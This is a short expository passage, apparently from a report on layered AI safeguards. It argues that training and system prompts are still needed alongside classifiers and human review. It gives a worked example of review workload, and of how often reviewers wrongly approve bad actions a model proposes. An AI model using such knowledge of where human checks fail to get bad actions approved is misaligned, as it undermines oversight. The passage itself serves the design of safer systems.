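### Why training and prompts are still needed

Training and system prompts cover much of what these outside layers miss, including advice and the choice between permitted actions. Classifiers are themselves fine-tuned models, so they also depend on training. Operators can use a system prompt to tell the model what they want before it acts, whereas the model can learn this from a refused tool call only after it has tried the wrong thing.

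Good behaviour by the model also makes the other layers more practical. Suppose a service with 200,000 uses a day has a check that refers every bad action, and nothing else, to a person. If the model proposes a bad action in 10% of uses, staff have 20,000 cases a day to review, which takes 44 hours at eight seconds each. If training and a clear system prompt reduce the rate to 0.1%, staff have 200 cases, which take less than half an hour. If staff wrongly approve 40% of these cases, as Yan's participants did when they decided on every action, 8,000 bad actions a day go ahead with the first model and 80 with the second.
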